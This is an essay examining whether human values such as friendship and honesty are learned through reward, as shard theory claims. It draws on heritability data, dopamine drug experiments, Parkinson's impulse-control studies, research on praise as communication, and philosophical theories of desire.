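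This is also the basis of Turner's reply. He points out that mathematical skill is heritable, but genes can hardly have hard-coded it, since our ancestors faced little selection pressure to do mathematics. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how their initial random wiring forms. He expects similar explanations for values and biases. Pope guesses that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He says shard theory doesn't predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

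Miller also argued that if genes only set up a reward system before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. Heritability often rises with age instead. He cites a rise from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood for intelligence, though intelligence is not a value.

Byrnes finds this unsurprising. He imagines Alice, whose inborn drives make authoritarian ideas appealing but who grows up without hearing any. She can't become an authoritarian until she comes across the arguments for it. More generally, he thinks people try out different ways of living and keep the ones that suit them, so adults end up closer to their inborn dispositions than children do. Inborn drives can also change with age without learning, as sex drive does at puberty.

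The simple value estimate behaves the same way. Suppose that, because of a genetic difference, one child gets a reward of 1 from company and another gets 0.5. Both start with an estimate of 0 and learn at a rate of 0.1.

| Visits from friends | Sociable child's estimate | Other child's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

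Genetic differences in reward are present from the start, but they become differences in values only through experience. Political attitudes seem to follow this pattern. In 2009, Hatemi and colleagues found no clear genetic influence on these attitudes in childhood and adolescence, but a considerable one in young adults who had left their parents' home.

So Miller's evidence refutes a theory in which everyone has the same inborn reward and only upbringing makes people differ. Reward could still train values, because genes can affect values by affecting reward. But if shard theory is compatible with almost any level of heritability, then no level of heritability can support it either, and its claim about the origin of values needs some other test.

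There are at least two possible tests, though neither would be easy to carry out. One is to compare identical twins' feelings about something that only one of them has had the chance to enjoy. If genes act through reward, the twins should be less alike in those feelings. Another is to study what the genes behind a value do. If genes that make people more egalitarian worked mainly by making other people's distress more unpleasant, that would fit the origin claim. If they made people egalitarian without changing what they found rewarding or how they learned from it, that would count against it.

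### Why evolution might reward things other than fitness

Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet genes build many separate drives instead of a single reward for descendants. One reason is that no circuit can count a mouse's great-grandchildren while the mouse is deciding whether to cross a field. Another is that, even if a circuit could, the count would be a poor signal to learn from.

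In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that lived among food and predators. Each creature inherited two small networks. One stayed fixed for life and rated how good the creature's current situation was. The other controlled the creature's actions and learned from those ratings. Ackley and Littman never specified what should count as good. Creatures with misleading ratings tended to die without offspring, so networks that gave useful ratings spread. Populations that could both evolve and learn generally survived longer than populations that could only evolve.

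Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave the idea a precise form in 2009. For each reward function that a designer could build, imagine a creature that spends its life learning from it, and measure the creature's average fitness over the environments it might be born into. In symbols:

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(r)]

Here R is the set of reward functions available, F(r) is the fitness of a creature that learns from r, and E is the average. The best reward function, r*, doesn't have to resemble F. In one simulation, fitness depended only on how much time the creature spent not hungry. The creature couldn't eat while thirsty, so the best reward function punished thirst as well as hunger.

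The reason is that learners have limited time. Suppose that reaching food takes ten choices between two paths, and that one mistake ends the attempt. A creature that chooses at random will get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts, so if only food is rewarding, it may starve before it has anything to learn from. If water after the fifth choice is also rewarding, the creature can learn from reaching the water, which will happen about once in 32 attempts. If one success is enough to learn the way there, it will need about another 32 attempts to find the food, or 64 in all. With unlimited time, it wouldn't need the reward for water.

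The things people value often take decades to increase their number of descendants, if they ever do. A child who had to discover from her number of descendants that friends are useful would learn it too late. Inborn rewards for company, approval and a friend's happiness would solve that problem, which makes Byrnes's proposal more plausible. But such rewards can also mislead. For example, a creature may have an inborn reward for finding water, and a spring may lie halfway to its food. If the spring dries up and the creature finds a shorter way to the food, the reward only sends it on a detour. Because human surroundings have varied so much, there is reason to expect inborn rewards for general things, such as the approval of people one admires, with the details left to learning.

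### How much inborn reward can the thesis absorb?

Proponents of shard theory can add inborn rewards whenever they need them, which makes the theory harder to refute. Each addition also weakens the claim that values are learned.

| Inborn rewards | What learning has to supply | How much "values are learned" says |
|---|---|---|
| A few for things like sugar, warmth and pain | Nearly everything, including any concern for others | A great deal |
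| Dozens, including sympathy and approval | Whom to care about, which norms to follow and how | A fair amount about particular values, less about their general themes |
| One for each major value, such as justice | Mostly how to recognise the value and act on it | Very little |

Pope and Turner's description of inborn reward circuits as "crude" suggests the top row. The middle row now looks more likely, because evidence from body chemistry and rapid defensive reactions shows that the steering part of the brain is quite elaborate, and sympathy is hard to explain unless that part also has some social circuitry. The inaccessibility argument still makes the bottom row unlikely, because no simple detector can recognize justice.

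Byrnes estimates that it would take perhaps thousands of lines of code to describe a person's inborn reward, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes. He likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and no one has a separate gene for liking each of these. This is a good argument that learning supplies most of the detail in what people value, but the number of lines doesn't measure importance. A single inborn rule that makes a friend's suffering unpleasant could affect a person's life more than a thousand learned preferences for particular foods and places.

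To make the origin claim definite, its defenders would have to state which differences in experience would give people with the same inborn drives different values. If the girl had grown up with another grandmother, she would presumably have loved that one, and perhaps that grandmother's garden instead of a kitchen, so her particular attachments are learned in that sense. But a different childhood of ordinary kindness is much less likely to have left her attached to nobody.

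## Do people acquire values such as friendship and honesty through reward?

A girl who grows up with ordinary kindness will probably become attached to someone. It is less obvious how she comes to care about honesty, which no inborn circuit can detect and which often puts her at a disadvantage. According to the thesis, reward trained that value too, but most of the evidence for reward-driven learning comes from thirsty rodents. That evidence bears on honesty only if the dopamine system trains people's choices much as it trains a rat's, can give people strong new desires, and responds to praise and smiles as well as to juice. Those social rewards must also produce something like a moral value, not just skill at getting praised.

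### Dopamine drugs and learning in people

In *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006) tested whether dopamine affects what people learn to choose. They gave 13 healthy volunteers L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, and another 13 haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. The volunteers lay in a brain scanner and chose between unfamiliar symbols. In one pair, the better symbol paid £1 on 80 per cent of trials and the worse one on 20 per cent. Another pair had the same odds, but of losing £1. The researchers told the volunteers they would keep their winnings, but paid everyone the same amount.

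People on L-DOPA won £66.70 on average and people on haloperidol won £61.00, but the two groups lost about the same amount. Neither drug significantly changed mood or how quickly people responded, so the extra winnings probably didn't come from feeling happier or more alert.

Activity in the striatum followed the prediction error on each trial, with larger swings under L-DOPA. From the size of these swings, the researchers estimated how much a £1 win counted for in each group. If it counted for £1.00 under a placebo, it counted for £1.29 under L-DOPA and £0.71 under haloperidol. They put these figures into a simple model in which a symbol's value moves towards each new outcome, and the model reproduced people's choices. In such a model, the values settle near the average payoff:

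| Drug | Better symbol | Worse symbol | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-DOPA | 0.8 × 1.29 = 1.03 | 0.2 × 1.29 = 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Placebo | 0.8 × 1.00 = 0.80 | 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Haloperidol | 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57 | 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.14 | 0.43 |

The model picks the better symbol more reliably when the gap is wider. If this held up, it would be the human counterpart of the laser experiments in rats.

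The original finding has not held up well. In *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023) tried to repeat the winning half of the experiment with 31 men, who each took both drugs and a placebo in separate sessions. The men averaged 39.7 rewards on L-DOPA, 39.6 on haloperidol and 40.8 on the placebo. The scans also showed little sign that the drugs changed prediction errors. The researchers left out the losing pair and used higher doses, which may partly explain why they didn't find the original effect.

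Both drugs did lower the *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence a person gathers before making a choice, which affects choosing rather than learning. This shared effect is odd because one drug supplies dopamine and the other blocks its receptors. Chakroun and colleagues suggest that low doses of haloperidol mostly block the receptors through which the brain limits its own dopamine release, so that release goes up. Pessiglione's dose was half of theirs, so haloperidol may have increased dopamine release in the original experiment too.

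*L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* adds that Pessiglione and colleagues found stronger prediction errors under L-DOPA only in comparison with haloperidol, not with the placebo. The paper also reports that L-DOPA weakened the striatum's response to better-than-expected outcomes, whether people were earning for themselves or for someone else. *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* reports that levodopa (another name for L-DOPA) did not change how people used values they had already learned.

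The animal evidence still makes it likely that dopamine helps to train people's choices. The drug experiments add less support than one would hope, and they studied symbols worth £1 rather than values such as friendship and honesty.

### New compulsions in Parkinson's patients

Doctors have seen much larger effects in people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys neurons that make dopamine. The treatment is levodopa or a *dopamine agonist*, a drug that activates dopamine receptors as dopamine would. Some patients on agonists start to gamble, shop or pursue sex compulsively.

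Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, working with several colleagues, assessed 3,090 patients without knowing which drugs each one took. MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control* gives the rates that the team first presented at a conference:

| Disorder | With an agonist | Without an agonist |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
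| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Most of the patients who took no agonist still took another dopamine drug. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, 98.1 per cent of the whole sample took levodopa or an agonist, so the table largely compares one kind of dopamine treatment with another. A drug manufacturer supported the study. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found similar rates among 470 patients in Luxembourg: 15.4 per cent with agonists and 6.9 per cent without.

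A survey like this can't rule out that the patients on agonists differed in other ways. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those with compulsions were more likely to have had earlier impulse problems. If doctors happened to prescribe agonists to such people more often, the survey would overstate the drugs' effect. But the same study found that the risk rose with the dose. Compulsions also occur in people who take agonists for prolactinoma, a usually benign tumour of the pituitary gland. *Treatment of Prolactinoma* cites a comparison in which 8 per cent of treated patients and none of the controls reported hypersexuality. The drugs very probably cause some of these compulsions.

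There are at least two ways in which a drug could do this, and they matter differently for the thesis. It could distort learning, so that the brain builds up a high value for gambling. Suppose a slot machine leaves a player 4 ahead one time in ten and 1 behind the other nine times. The average is −0.5 per play, and an accurate value estimate settles there. But a dip in dopamine normally signals a loss, and a drug that keeps the receptors active might hide most of the dip. If only a fifth of each negative error got through, the estimate would settle where the two kinds of error balance:

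0.1 × (4 − V) = 0.2 × 0.9 × (V + 1)

This gives V ≈ 0.79, so the player's brain would rate a losing game as well worth playing. Alternatively, the drug could leave what the player has learned unchanged and strengthen the pull of anything attractive, as salt deficiency strengthened the pull of one lever for Berridge's rats.

Stopping the drug should help to distinguish a false estimate from a present pull. A false estimate of 0.79 would remain after the patient stopped the drug and would fall only as the patient kept playing and losing, whereas a present pull should fade with the drug. *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie, 2013) describes clinical reports of behaviour that resolves after patients stop or reduce the agonist. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most such behaviours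 were more common in people taking agonists than in people who had stopped, even though patients with compulsions are presumably the most likely to stop.

So the evidence leans towards a present pull, but it is thin. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, knew of only four reports on how often the behaviour ends or persists. Recovery can also have ordinary causes, such as a husband taking away the credit cards. A patient who goes back on the drug a year later would provide better evidence. If he wanted the same slot machines on the first day, before winning anything, then his brain had kept the learned value and the drug had restored its influence.

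Either way, these patients show that interfering with dopamine signalling can change what an adult pursues, which is more than the symbol experiments show. But the new desires are for money, sex, food and shopping. The closest to an ordinary value is "hobbyism", excessive absorption in a hobby, which the PRISM survey found in 14.7 per cent of patients. Many patients would presumably like to be rid of their compulsions, like the gambler who disowns his learned desire. Nobody designed these surveys to test whether agonists make people more loyal or truthful.

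### Praise and money in the scanner

Friendship is easier to explain through reward than honesty is, because time with a friend includes many things that could act as reward within seconds, such as a laugh or a hand on the shoulder. It therefore matters little that the brain links behavior to reward only over short delays. The explanation does require that the reward system respond to such things.

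Brain imaging suggests that people do acquire such values through reward. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies in which praise, facial expressions and news about one's reputation activated brain areas that also respond to food, water or money. Some scientists have concluded that the brain values all of these on a common scale.

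There are two problems with inferring the thesis from these images. First, the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine. Schonberg (2010) describes this as a general metabolic signal. Blood flow in the striatum can rise because of dopamine or because of other input to the same tissue. Second, an area that responds to both praise and money may contain different neurons for each.

The other problem, which even a perfect scanner wouldn't solve, is that the overlap between brain responses to praise and money doesn't show that approval is innately rewarding. Herd knew of no hard evidence that it is. Nobody is born wanting money, and one would expect the same overlap if praise and money were both secondary reinforcers. The images make it plausible that praise can reward people, but they don't show how praise became rewarding or what people learn from it.

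### Moral aversion as a learned value

Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, has proposed that people could acquire moral aversions through reward learning, by storing negative values for certain kinds of act, much as a rat stores a positive value for pressing a lever. For example, a child who hits her brother, hears him cry and gets scolded comes to attach a negative value to hitting itself. Because this kind of learning doesn't record why the act was bad, the aversion should persist in situations where the act does no harm.

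In 2012, Cushman and colleagues tested this by asking people to carry out pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter's face. Although the participants knew that nobody would get hurt, their blood vessels constricted more, a sign of stress, than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similarly strenuous movements that weren't pretend attacks.

Someone who disliked only the consequences of shooting people should have been calm, so the result fits a value that attaches to the act. But hardly any of the participants can have been punished for shooting people. The aversion would have to spread from milder acts, such as hitting a classmate, and the reward-learning account doesn't specify how far it should spread. Alternatively, participants may have involuntarily pictured a real shooting and been upset by its consequences. Aversion to the act itself also suits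 acts with a characteristic movement. Lying and telling the truth can involve almost the same movements, so a learned aversion to lying would have to attach to something more abstract, such as saying what one believes to be false.

### Praise as a message

Cushman also worked on the strongest evidence that reward and punishment do something other than reinforce behavior in human teaching. When a parent gives a two-year-old a sweet for using the toilet, the child might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it must be right because his parents rewarded it. Ho and colleagues call the first reinforcement and the second communication, and they looked for a case in which a teacher who intended one would behave differently from a teacher who intended the other.

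The experiments used a square garden of nine tiles. A virtual dog started at the bottom left and had to reach a house at the top right by going up two tiles and right two, without stepping on the flower beds. In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 separate moves by different dogs and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

Suppose a teacher gives the dog 1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. The dog goes up twice and right once, earning 3. He then goes down twice through the flowers, losing 2, and steps left out of them, which is correct and earns 1. He is back where he started and is 2 ahead. If he has ten moves, he can do this loop once and then walk to the house for another 4, making 6, while going straight home would earn only 4. So a dog that wants as much reward as possible should trample the flowers first, and with unlimited moves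 he should never go home. But a dog that treats the rewards as information about which moves are correct will easily learn the route.

A teacher who thinks of reward as an incentive should avoid creating such loops. But 36 of the 39 people created at least one that a dog would gain from, by their own judgement of what a dog would put up with. On average, the six-move loop earned a dog 1.2. The proportion of people who created these loops was almost the same when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40) or only praise and scolding (35 of 40), so mixing treats with words doesn't explain the result.

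People might still learn to teach better when a dog exploits their rewards, so another experiment let them train a dog that responded to their feedback. Some of the 180 participants had a dog that maximised reward, and others had one that read the feedback as a message. The second group succeeded. The first group got their dogs to stay on the path but mostly couldn't get them into the house, because the dogs kept turning back to earn more rewards. These participants didn't cut the rewards in response. The same thing happened when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking mud across a white carpet.

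However, when a dog behaved perfectly for seven days in a row, people gradually praised it less, and by the end the six-move loop no longer clearly produced a net reward. Some of the teachers' generosity may therefore be limited to the start of training.

The bigger limitation is that all this evidence is about teachers. Parents could intend praise as a message while their children's brains process it as a plain reward. Evidence about learners is more scattered. Ho and colleagues cite work by Meyer and others showing that people who think a teacher already knows how able they are tend to take praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, perhaps because praise for easy work suggests that the teacher doesn't expect much. If praise were only a reward, its effect shouldn't switch from positive to negative depending on what the giver believes. People also tend to lose interest in an activity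 when a reward feels like an attempt to control them, and to gain interest when the reward shows that they are good at it.

Punishment may work similarly. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. This finding, too, is about expectations, which could be mistaken.

### What other people and language supply

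If praise is a message, it is one of many that a child receives. Children also copy adults' actions and goals. In a 1995 experiment by Meltzoff that Ho and colleagues mention, children who saw an adult try and fail to do something imitated what the adult had been trying to do. A child who can do this can learn a family's ways without being rewarded for each one. A parent can also tell her "we don't read other people's letters" even if she has never read one.

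The 2024 review of shard theory argues that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans probably come from what others have told or shown them. It also distinguishes two influences on attention. Things can attract attention from the bottom up because they are bright, loud or have been rewarding, but people can also direct their attention from the top down according to a goal, as when someone decides to concentrate on a dull lecture. The review argues that shard theory leaves out this top-down influence.

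Pope and Turner could answer that shards act on plans, so a shard can also direct attention top-down. But they say their account leaves out moral reflection, cultural transmission and learned reinforcers, which could explain most of how people come to value honesty.

Beren Millidge, who broadly agrees with shard theory, thinks children learn values such as honesty mainly by predicting what people will say, which is also how they learn everything else about language. Their inborn drives give some of the words their force. In his view, societies worked out these values over a very long time, under pressure from people's drives and from what large groups need to hold together, and the results are stored in language.

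A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a girl has heard the word "honest" mostly alongside three ideas, and that a new word takes on the average of the feelings she attaches to the ideas she hears it with.

| Idea | Share of the company | Feeling about it |
|---|---|---|
| People trusting you | 0.5 | +3 |
| Being a good friend | 0.25 | +4 |
| Getting into trouble | 0.25 | −2 |

The average is 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 2, so she would feel warmly about honesty before anyone had rewarded her for it. Her feelings about trust, friends and trouble may come from reward, but she learned how they relate to honesty by listening.

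The weak point is that knowing what a culture values is different from valuing it. A historian can predict exactly what a duellist would say about honour without wanting to fight anyone, and a confidence trickster understands honesty very well. Something has to make the prediction matter to the person who makes it. Millidge says this is the key difficulty, and that it isn't clear how basic rewards make people "truly want" particular outcomes, if they do. (He still draws a practical conclusion for AI. People's talk about values reflects their ideals better than their behaviour does, so he thinks developers should use an AI system's verbal knowledge of morality to evaluate its plans.)

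### Could approval and understanding be the reward?

A defender of the thesis can argue that a child may learn what other people want from messages, examples and words, but that only reward explains why she comes to want it too. In Byrnes's theory, people have an inborn drive for the approval of those they admire. A girl who admires her grandmother and realises that her grandmother admires honesty therefore gets a reward for being honest, or even for thinking of herself as honest. Working out what someone means may also be rewarding. On this account, whether a child adopts the values she learns about from her culture depends on reward.

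I think most of the evidence above is compatible with this reply, but so is almost any other evidence. If a child follows a rule that nobody praised her for following, a defender can say that she imagined the praise. If she was only mocked for following it, the defender can say that she enjoyed feeling superior. To make the reply testable, its defenders would have to say in advance what counts as a reward and measure it separately from the value it is supposed to explain.

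For example, researchers could measure how hard children will work for a smile or praise in an unrelated game. They could then teach the children a new rule, check how well each child understands it, and observe which children follow it when alone. If children learn to follow the rule because approval rewards them, then among those who understand it equally well, the children who care most about approval should follow it most. If their interest in approval made no difference, that would count against the reply.

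Ho and colleagues describe one group of autism theories that emphasises difficulty in reasoning about other people's minds and another that emphasises weaker reward from social contact. Researchers usually treat these as competing explanations. But if praise works only on people who can tell what it is for, someone who has trouble understanding it could seem uninterested in it. A study of how people acquire norms would therefore have to measure both how well they understand praise and how rewarding they find it.

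### Two ways of becoming honest

At six, the girl breaks a plate in her grandmother's kitchen and owns up, and her grandmother thanks her for telling the truth.

If reward trains her honesty directly, the thanks make owning up a little more likely next time. What she learns in the long run depends on what honesty and lying bring. Suppose that owning up is worth 0, because the thanks and the scolding cancel out, while a lie that works is worth 1 and a lie that fails costs 3. If people catch one lie in five, lying is worth on average

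0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

so it pays slightly better than the truth. It stops paying only when people catch more than one lie in four. Reward of this kind should therefore teach her to be truthful with her grandmother, who notices everything, and to lie to a teacher who never checks. Plenty of children do more or less that, and shard theory's emphasis on context fits it nicely. It explains less well why some people won't lie even when they are sure of getting away with it.

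If she takes the thanks as a message, she asks what her grandmother must want. Perhaps it is the truth, or perhaps it is only care with the plates. Say that she starts out thinking these equally likely, and that thanks would follow a confession 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her grandmother wants the truth becomes

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

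and a second confession, about spilt milk, takes it to 0.95. A value estimate with a learning rate of 0.1 would have covered only 19 per cent of the distance to its final level by then. The message also applies at once to the teacher who never checks, since what is right doesn't depend on who is looking. But it moves her only if she wants to do what her grandmother thinks right.

An experiment could separate these accounts by using the same logic as the one with rats and spoiled food. Children have heard about honesty for years, so researchers would need to teach them a new rule of the same sort. For instance, children could play a card game in which they must announce any card they accidentally see, and an adult praises them whenever they do. Later, the children learn that the adult had misunderstood the game and was praising them for speaking clearly. The praise was real and they enjoyed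 it, but it wasn't for following the rule. They then play alone while a hidden camera records whether they still announce the cards.

| What keeps a child to the rule | Playing alone before the news | Playing alone after the news |
|---|---|---|
| A value or habit that praise has trained | Announces | Still announces at first |
| A belief that the rule is right, based on the praise | Announces | Mostly stops |
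| A plan to get more praise | Doesn't bother | Doesn't bother |

The researchers would have to test separate groups of children before and after the news, because children tested twice could learn something from playing alone the first time. They would also have to test soon after the lesson. A forty-year-old woman who learned that her grandmother had been thanking her for speaking up, not for telling the truth, would probably stay honest, because by then she would have other reasons to be honest and years of practice.

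## Is reward what we desire, evidence about it, or set by our goals?

A woman who learned to be honest because her grandmother thanked her for it may still be honest at forty, when nobody thanks her. She may really want approval and have learned an indirect way to get it, or she may want to be honest, and approval only got her started. The second description fits better with the authority claim, which ranks learned values above reward. Experiments alone can't settle this, because the answer also depends on what it means to want something.

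In reinforcement learning, reward both updates the learner and defines what the learner is trying to get. One number can do both in a computer program, but De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, points out that it isn't obvious that anything in the brain could. To update a person, reward needs to be something simple that genes could build in, such as a response to sugar. But to define what a person is trying to get, it needs to be something that could plausibly be the point of their efforts, such as their children's happiness.

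A man who enjoys cruelty but rejects it is a difficult case for any solution. When a colleague stammers in a meeting, the man mimics him, the room laughs, and the man feels a thrill. Afterwards he feels guilty, and he also believes that cruelty is wrong however he feels about it. Suppose he can take either a pill that would stop him enjoying cruelty or one that would stop him feeling bad about it. He chooses the first without hesitation.

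### Innate reward as the aim

The simplest solution is to give both jobs to the innate signal. De Font-Reaulx calls this *nativism* and thinks much of neuroscience assumes it. It suits the learning rule, because a response to sugar stays fairly stable while the values learned from it change. It also fits the reward hypothesis, on which having a goal is just a matter of maximising reward. (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call that hypothesis one of three "dogmas" of reinforcement learning and want researchers to reconsider it.)

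De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism would reduce science and love to mere means and make wireheading the best possible life. But people regard even mild wireheading, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and can resist it when they think about it.

A nativist can reply that people have inborn rewards for company and for a friend's happiness, as the evidence on sympathy suggests. Love would then be more than a means of getting food. But the friend would still be a means of producing the reward signal, and an electrode could produce it just as well. The nativist could also say that someone who puts down the phone expects more reward from a good night's sleep. That may often be true, but it doesn't explain why anyone would refuse wireheading, which would give more reward than any night's sleep. Turner's explanation is that people refuse because wireheading would destroy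 what they care about now. A nativist can't use this explanation, since it only works if people care about something other than reward.

The man's choice of pill is also hard for nativism to explain. Suppose the thrill is worth 5 and the guilt costs 3.

| | If he mocks the colleague | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No pill | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 |
| Anti-guilt pill | 5 | 0 |
| Anti-thrill pill | −3 | 0 |

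The anti-guilt pill would give him 3 more units of reward each time. The anti-thrill pill would make him stop, so he would lose 2 units each time. If reward is his aim, he was wrong to pick the anti-thrill pill. A nativist could suppose that being decent brings him enough further reward to reverse this result, but would need separate evidence of it.

### Desire as a link to the reward system

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder connect desire to reward without saying that reward is what we desire. Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024) explains their theory and then criticises it.

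The philosopher Warren Quinn challenged the common view that wanting something just means being disposed to bring it about. He imagined Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can't give any reason for it. It seems wrong to say that Radioman *wants* the radios on, so a desire must involve more than a tendency to act.

Arpaly and Schroeder think that to want something for its own sake is to have a brain that treats it as a reward, so that representing it helps produce the signal that drives learning. In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back at the right moment, his partner smiles, and his brain releases a signal that makes him more likely to take that step again. The smile probably matters to him because it signifies something he wants for its own sake, such as approval.

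On this theory, the reward signal makes Juan's state a desire, but what he desires is approval. Similarly, a smoke alarm is an alarm because it makes a noise, but it detects smoke. Juan could want approval without knowing that he has a reward system. He can also want it while asleep, because the desire is a lasting connection in his brain rather than the signal itself. The theory therefore supports the content claim while keeping reward central to desire.

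Pober objects that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system. The system tracks both received and expected reward, and Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with its response to received reward. But people act on their desires before the reward arrives, so Pober identifies desire with the expectation of reward. He gives the example of Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought disgusting. She tries them to please her host and loves them. If desire depends on what she finds rewarding when she gets it, she seems to have wanted frog legs all along.

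Arpaly and Schroeder could answer by distinguishing between wanting a kind of thing and wanting a particular example of it. Marge may always have wanted delicious food, but wrongly believed that frog legs weren't delicious. It is harder to say which theory is right about addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder think that addiction makes the brain overestimate how rewarding a drug will be. Suppose the drug brings a reward of 2, but the brain predicts 10. On their theory, the addict's desire has a strength of only 2, and the rest of the drug's pull comes from a false prediction. They conclude that he may be less responsible for what he does. On Pober's theory, the desire has a strength of 10, so that argument fails.

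Ordinary speech doesn't settle this, since people say both that an addict badly wants the drug and that it isn't what he really wants. Pober also acknowledges that Berridge and Robinson, who supplied the evidence about addiction, don't think the circuits involved compute expected and received reward. But if Pober is right, a desire is very close to a learned value estimate, which would support Herd's version of the thesis.

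The cruel man's thrill suggests that he wants to humiliate people, or wants something that humiliating them brings him, such as the room's admiration. Arpaly and Schroeder also describe a punishment system that runs alongside the reward system, so he can be averse to hurting people at the same time. His choice makes sense if he is averse to the hurt itself, because the anti-guilt pill would lead him to cause more of it.

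But if his desire to humiliate people were stronger than his aversion, the theory would give him no reason to side with the aversion. The theory explains what he wants, but the authority claim is about which of his wants should count.

### Goals that define reward

Another solution is to derive reward from goals. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, salt is rewarding when it brings the body closer to its ideal sodium level. Juechems and Summerfield (2019) extend this model in *Where does value come from?* They propose that people also learn "setpoints" for things like financial stability and moral worth, and that getting closer to one is rewarding.

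Suppose a woman's target is 10 for both savings and friendship, and she is at 8 for savings and 3 for friendship, leaving gaps of 2 and 7. In a simple version of the theory, her brain produces reward only when the largest gap shrinks. Making a new friend is rewarding because it takes her friendship from 3 to 4 and shrinks that gap to 6. A bonus that takes her savings from 8 to 9 brings no reward because the friendship gap is still 7. This could explain why a pay rise means little to someone who is lonely.

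Goals affect what people find rewarding. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, cite evidence that runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time they had aimed for. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, tested whether a goal can make something rewarding immediately. People in a brain scanner learned by trial and error which choices to make. Success brought a familiar reward in some parts of the task and, in others, only a new picture that served as their goal. They learned in similar ways in both cases, and the pictures produced reward-like signals in dopamine circuits. People who did better on a separate test of executive function, which includes the ability to keep a goal in mind, also learned better from the pictures.

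In most experiments on choice, the most rewarding option is also the one the task requires. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the worst item instead of the best. An item's fit with the task explained people's choices and brain activity better than its reward value did. But the study also found separate signals for expected reward, so goals don't seem to replace reward.

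It is also unclear whether people in these experiments valued the goals for their own sake. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) points out that someone who follows a researcher's instructions may only want to feel capable or to impress the researcher. If so, the picture was rewarding as a sign of doing well, like a tick on an exam paper.

De Font-Reaulx's main objection is that the goal-based view leads to a regress. Nobody is born wanting to prove Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved statement about prime numbers. If a mathematician learned to want this, her learning must have been aimed at something. If it was aimed at an earlier goal, she must have acquired that goal somehow too. Molinaro and Collins themselves say the theory can become "somewhat circular".

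The regress could end with innate needs. Molinaro and Collins suggest that some goals get their value from bodily needs, and that people pick up others by watching what those around them pursue. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues propose another starting point, that people choose goals on which they sense they are making progress. A mathematician might then take up a problem because she is getting better at it, without first wanting the answer.

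Any of this can explain a goal that people pursue for its own sake only if a means can become an end. Rigoli describes a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues that suggests it can. Rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats sick. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar. The rats pressed it anyway, although they should have stopped if they had wanted the cue only as a means to the sugar.

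A value may become more independent the further it is from the original reward. In a 1980 study by Rescorla, animals learned that a visual cue predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the visual cue. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. Nobody has tested whether animals would work for such a tone after the food had lost its value. This independence has limits, because cues gradually stop motivating animals that keep encountering them without the innate reward.

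These experiments are about lights and tones, which are much more concrete than Goldbach's conjecture. Rigoli suggests how people might move from concrete ends to abstract ones. Someone who has been praised for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying his parents may infer that he values "respecting tradition", and then pursue that in new situations. Rigoli calls this speculative. He also argues that people can adopt the ends of others by imitation, which counts against the origin claim.

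Research on how goals become established is at an early stage. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, propose that people first hold the definition of a new goal in working memory, then with consistent experience form a simpler rule for what counts as success. This would explain how a goal becomes easier to learn from, but not why someone chose it.

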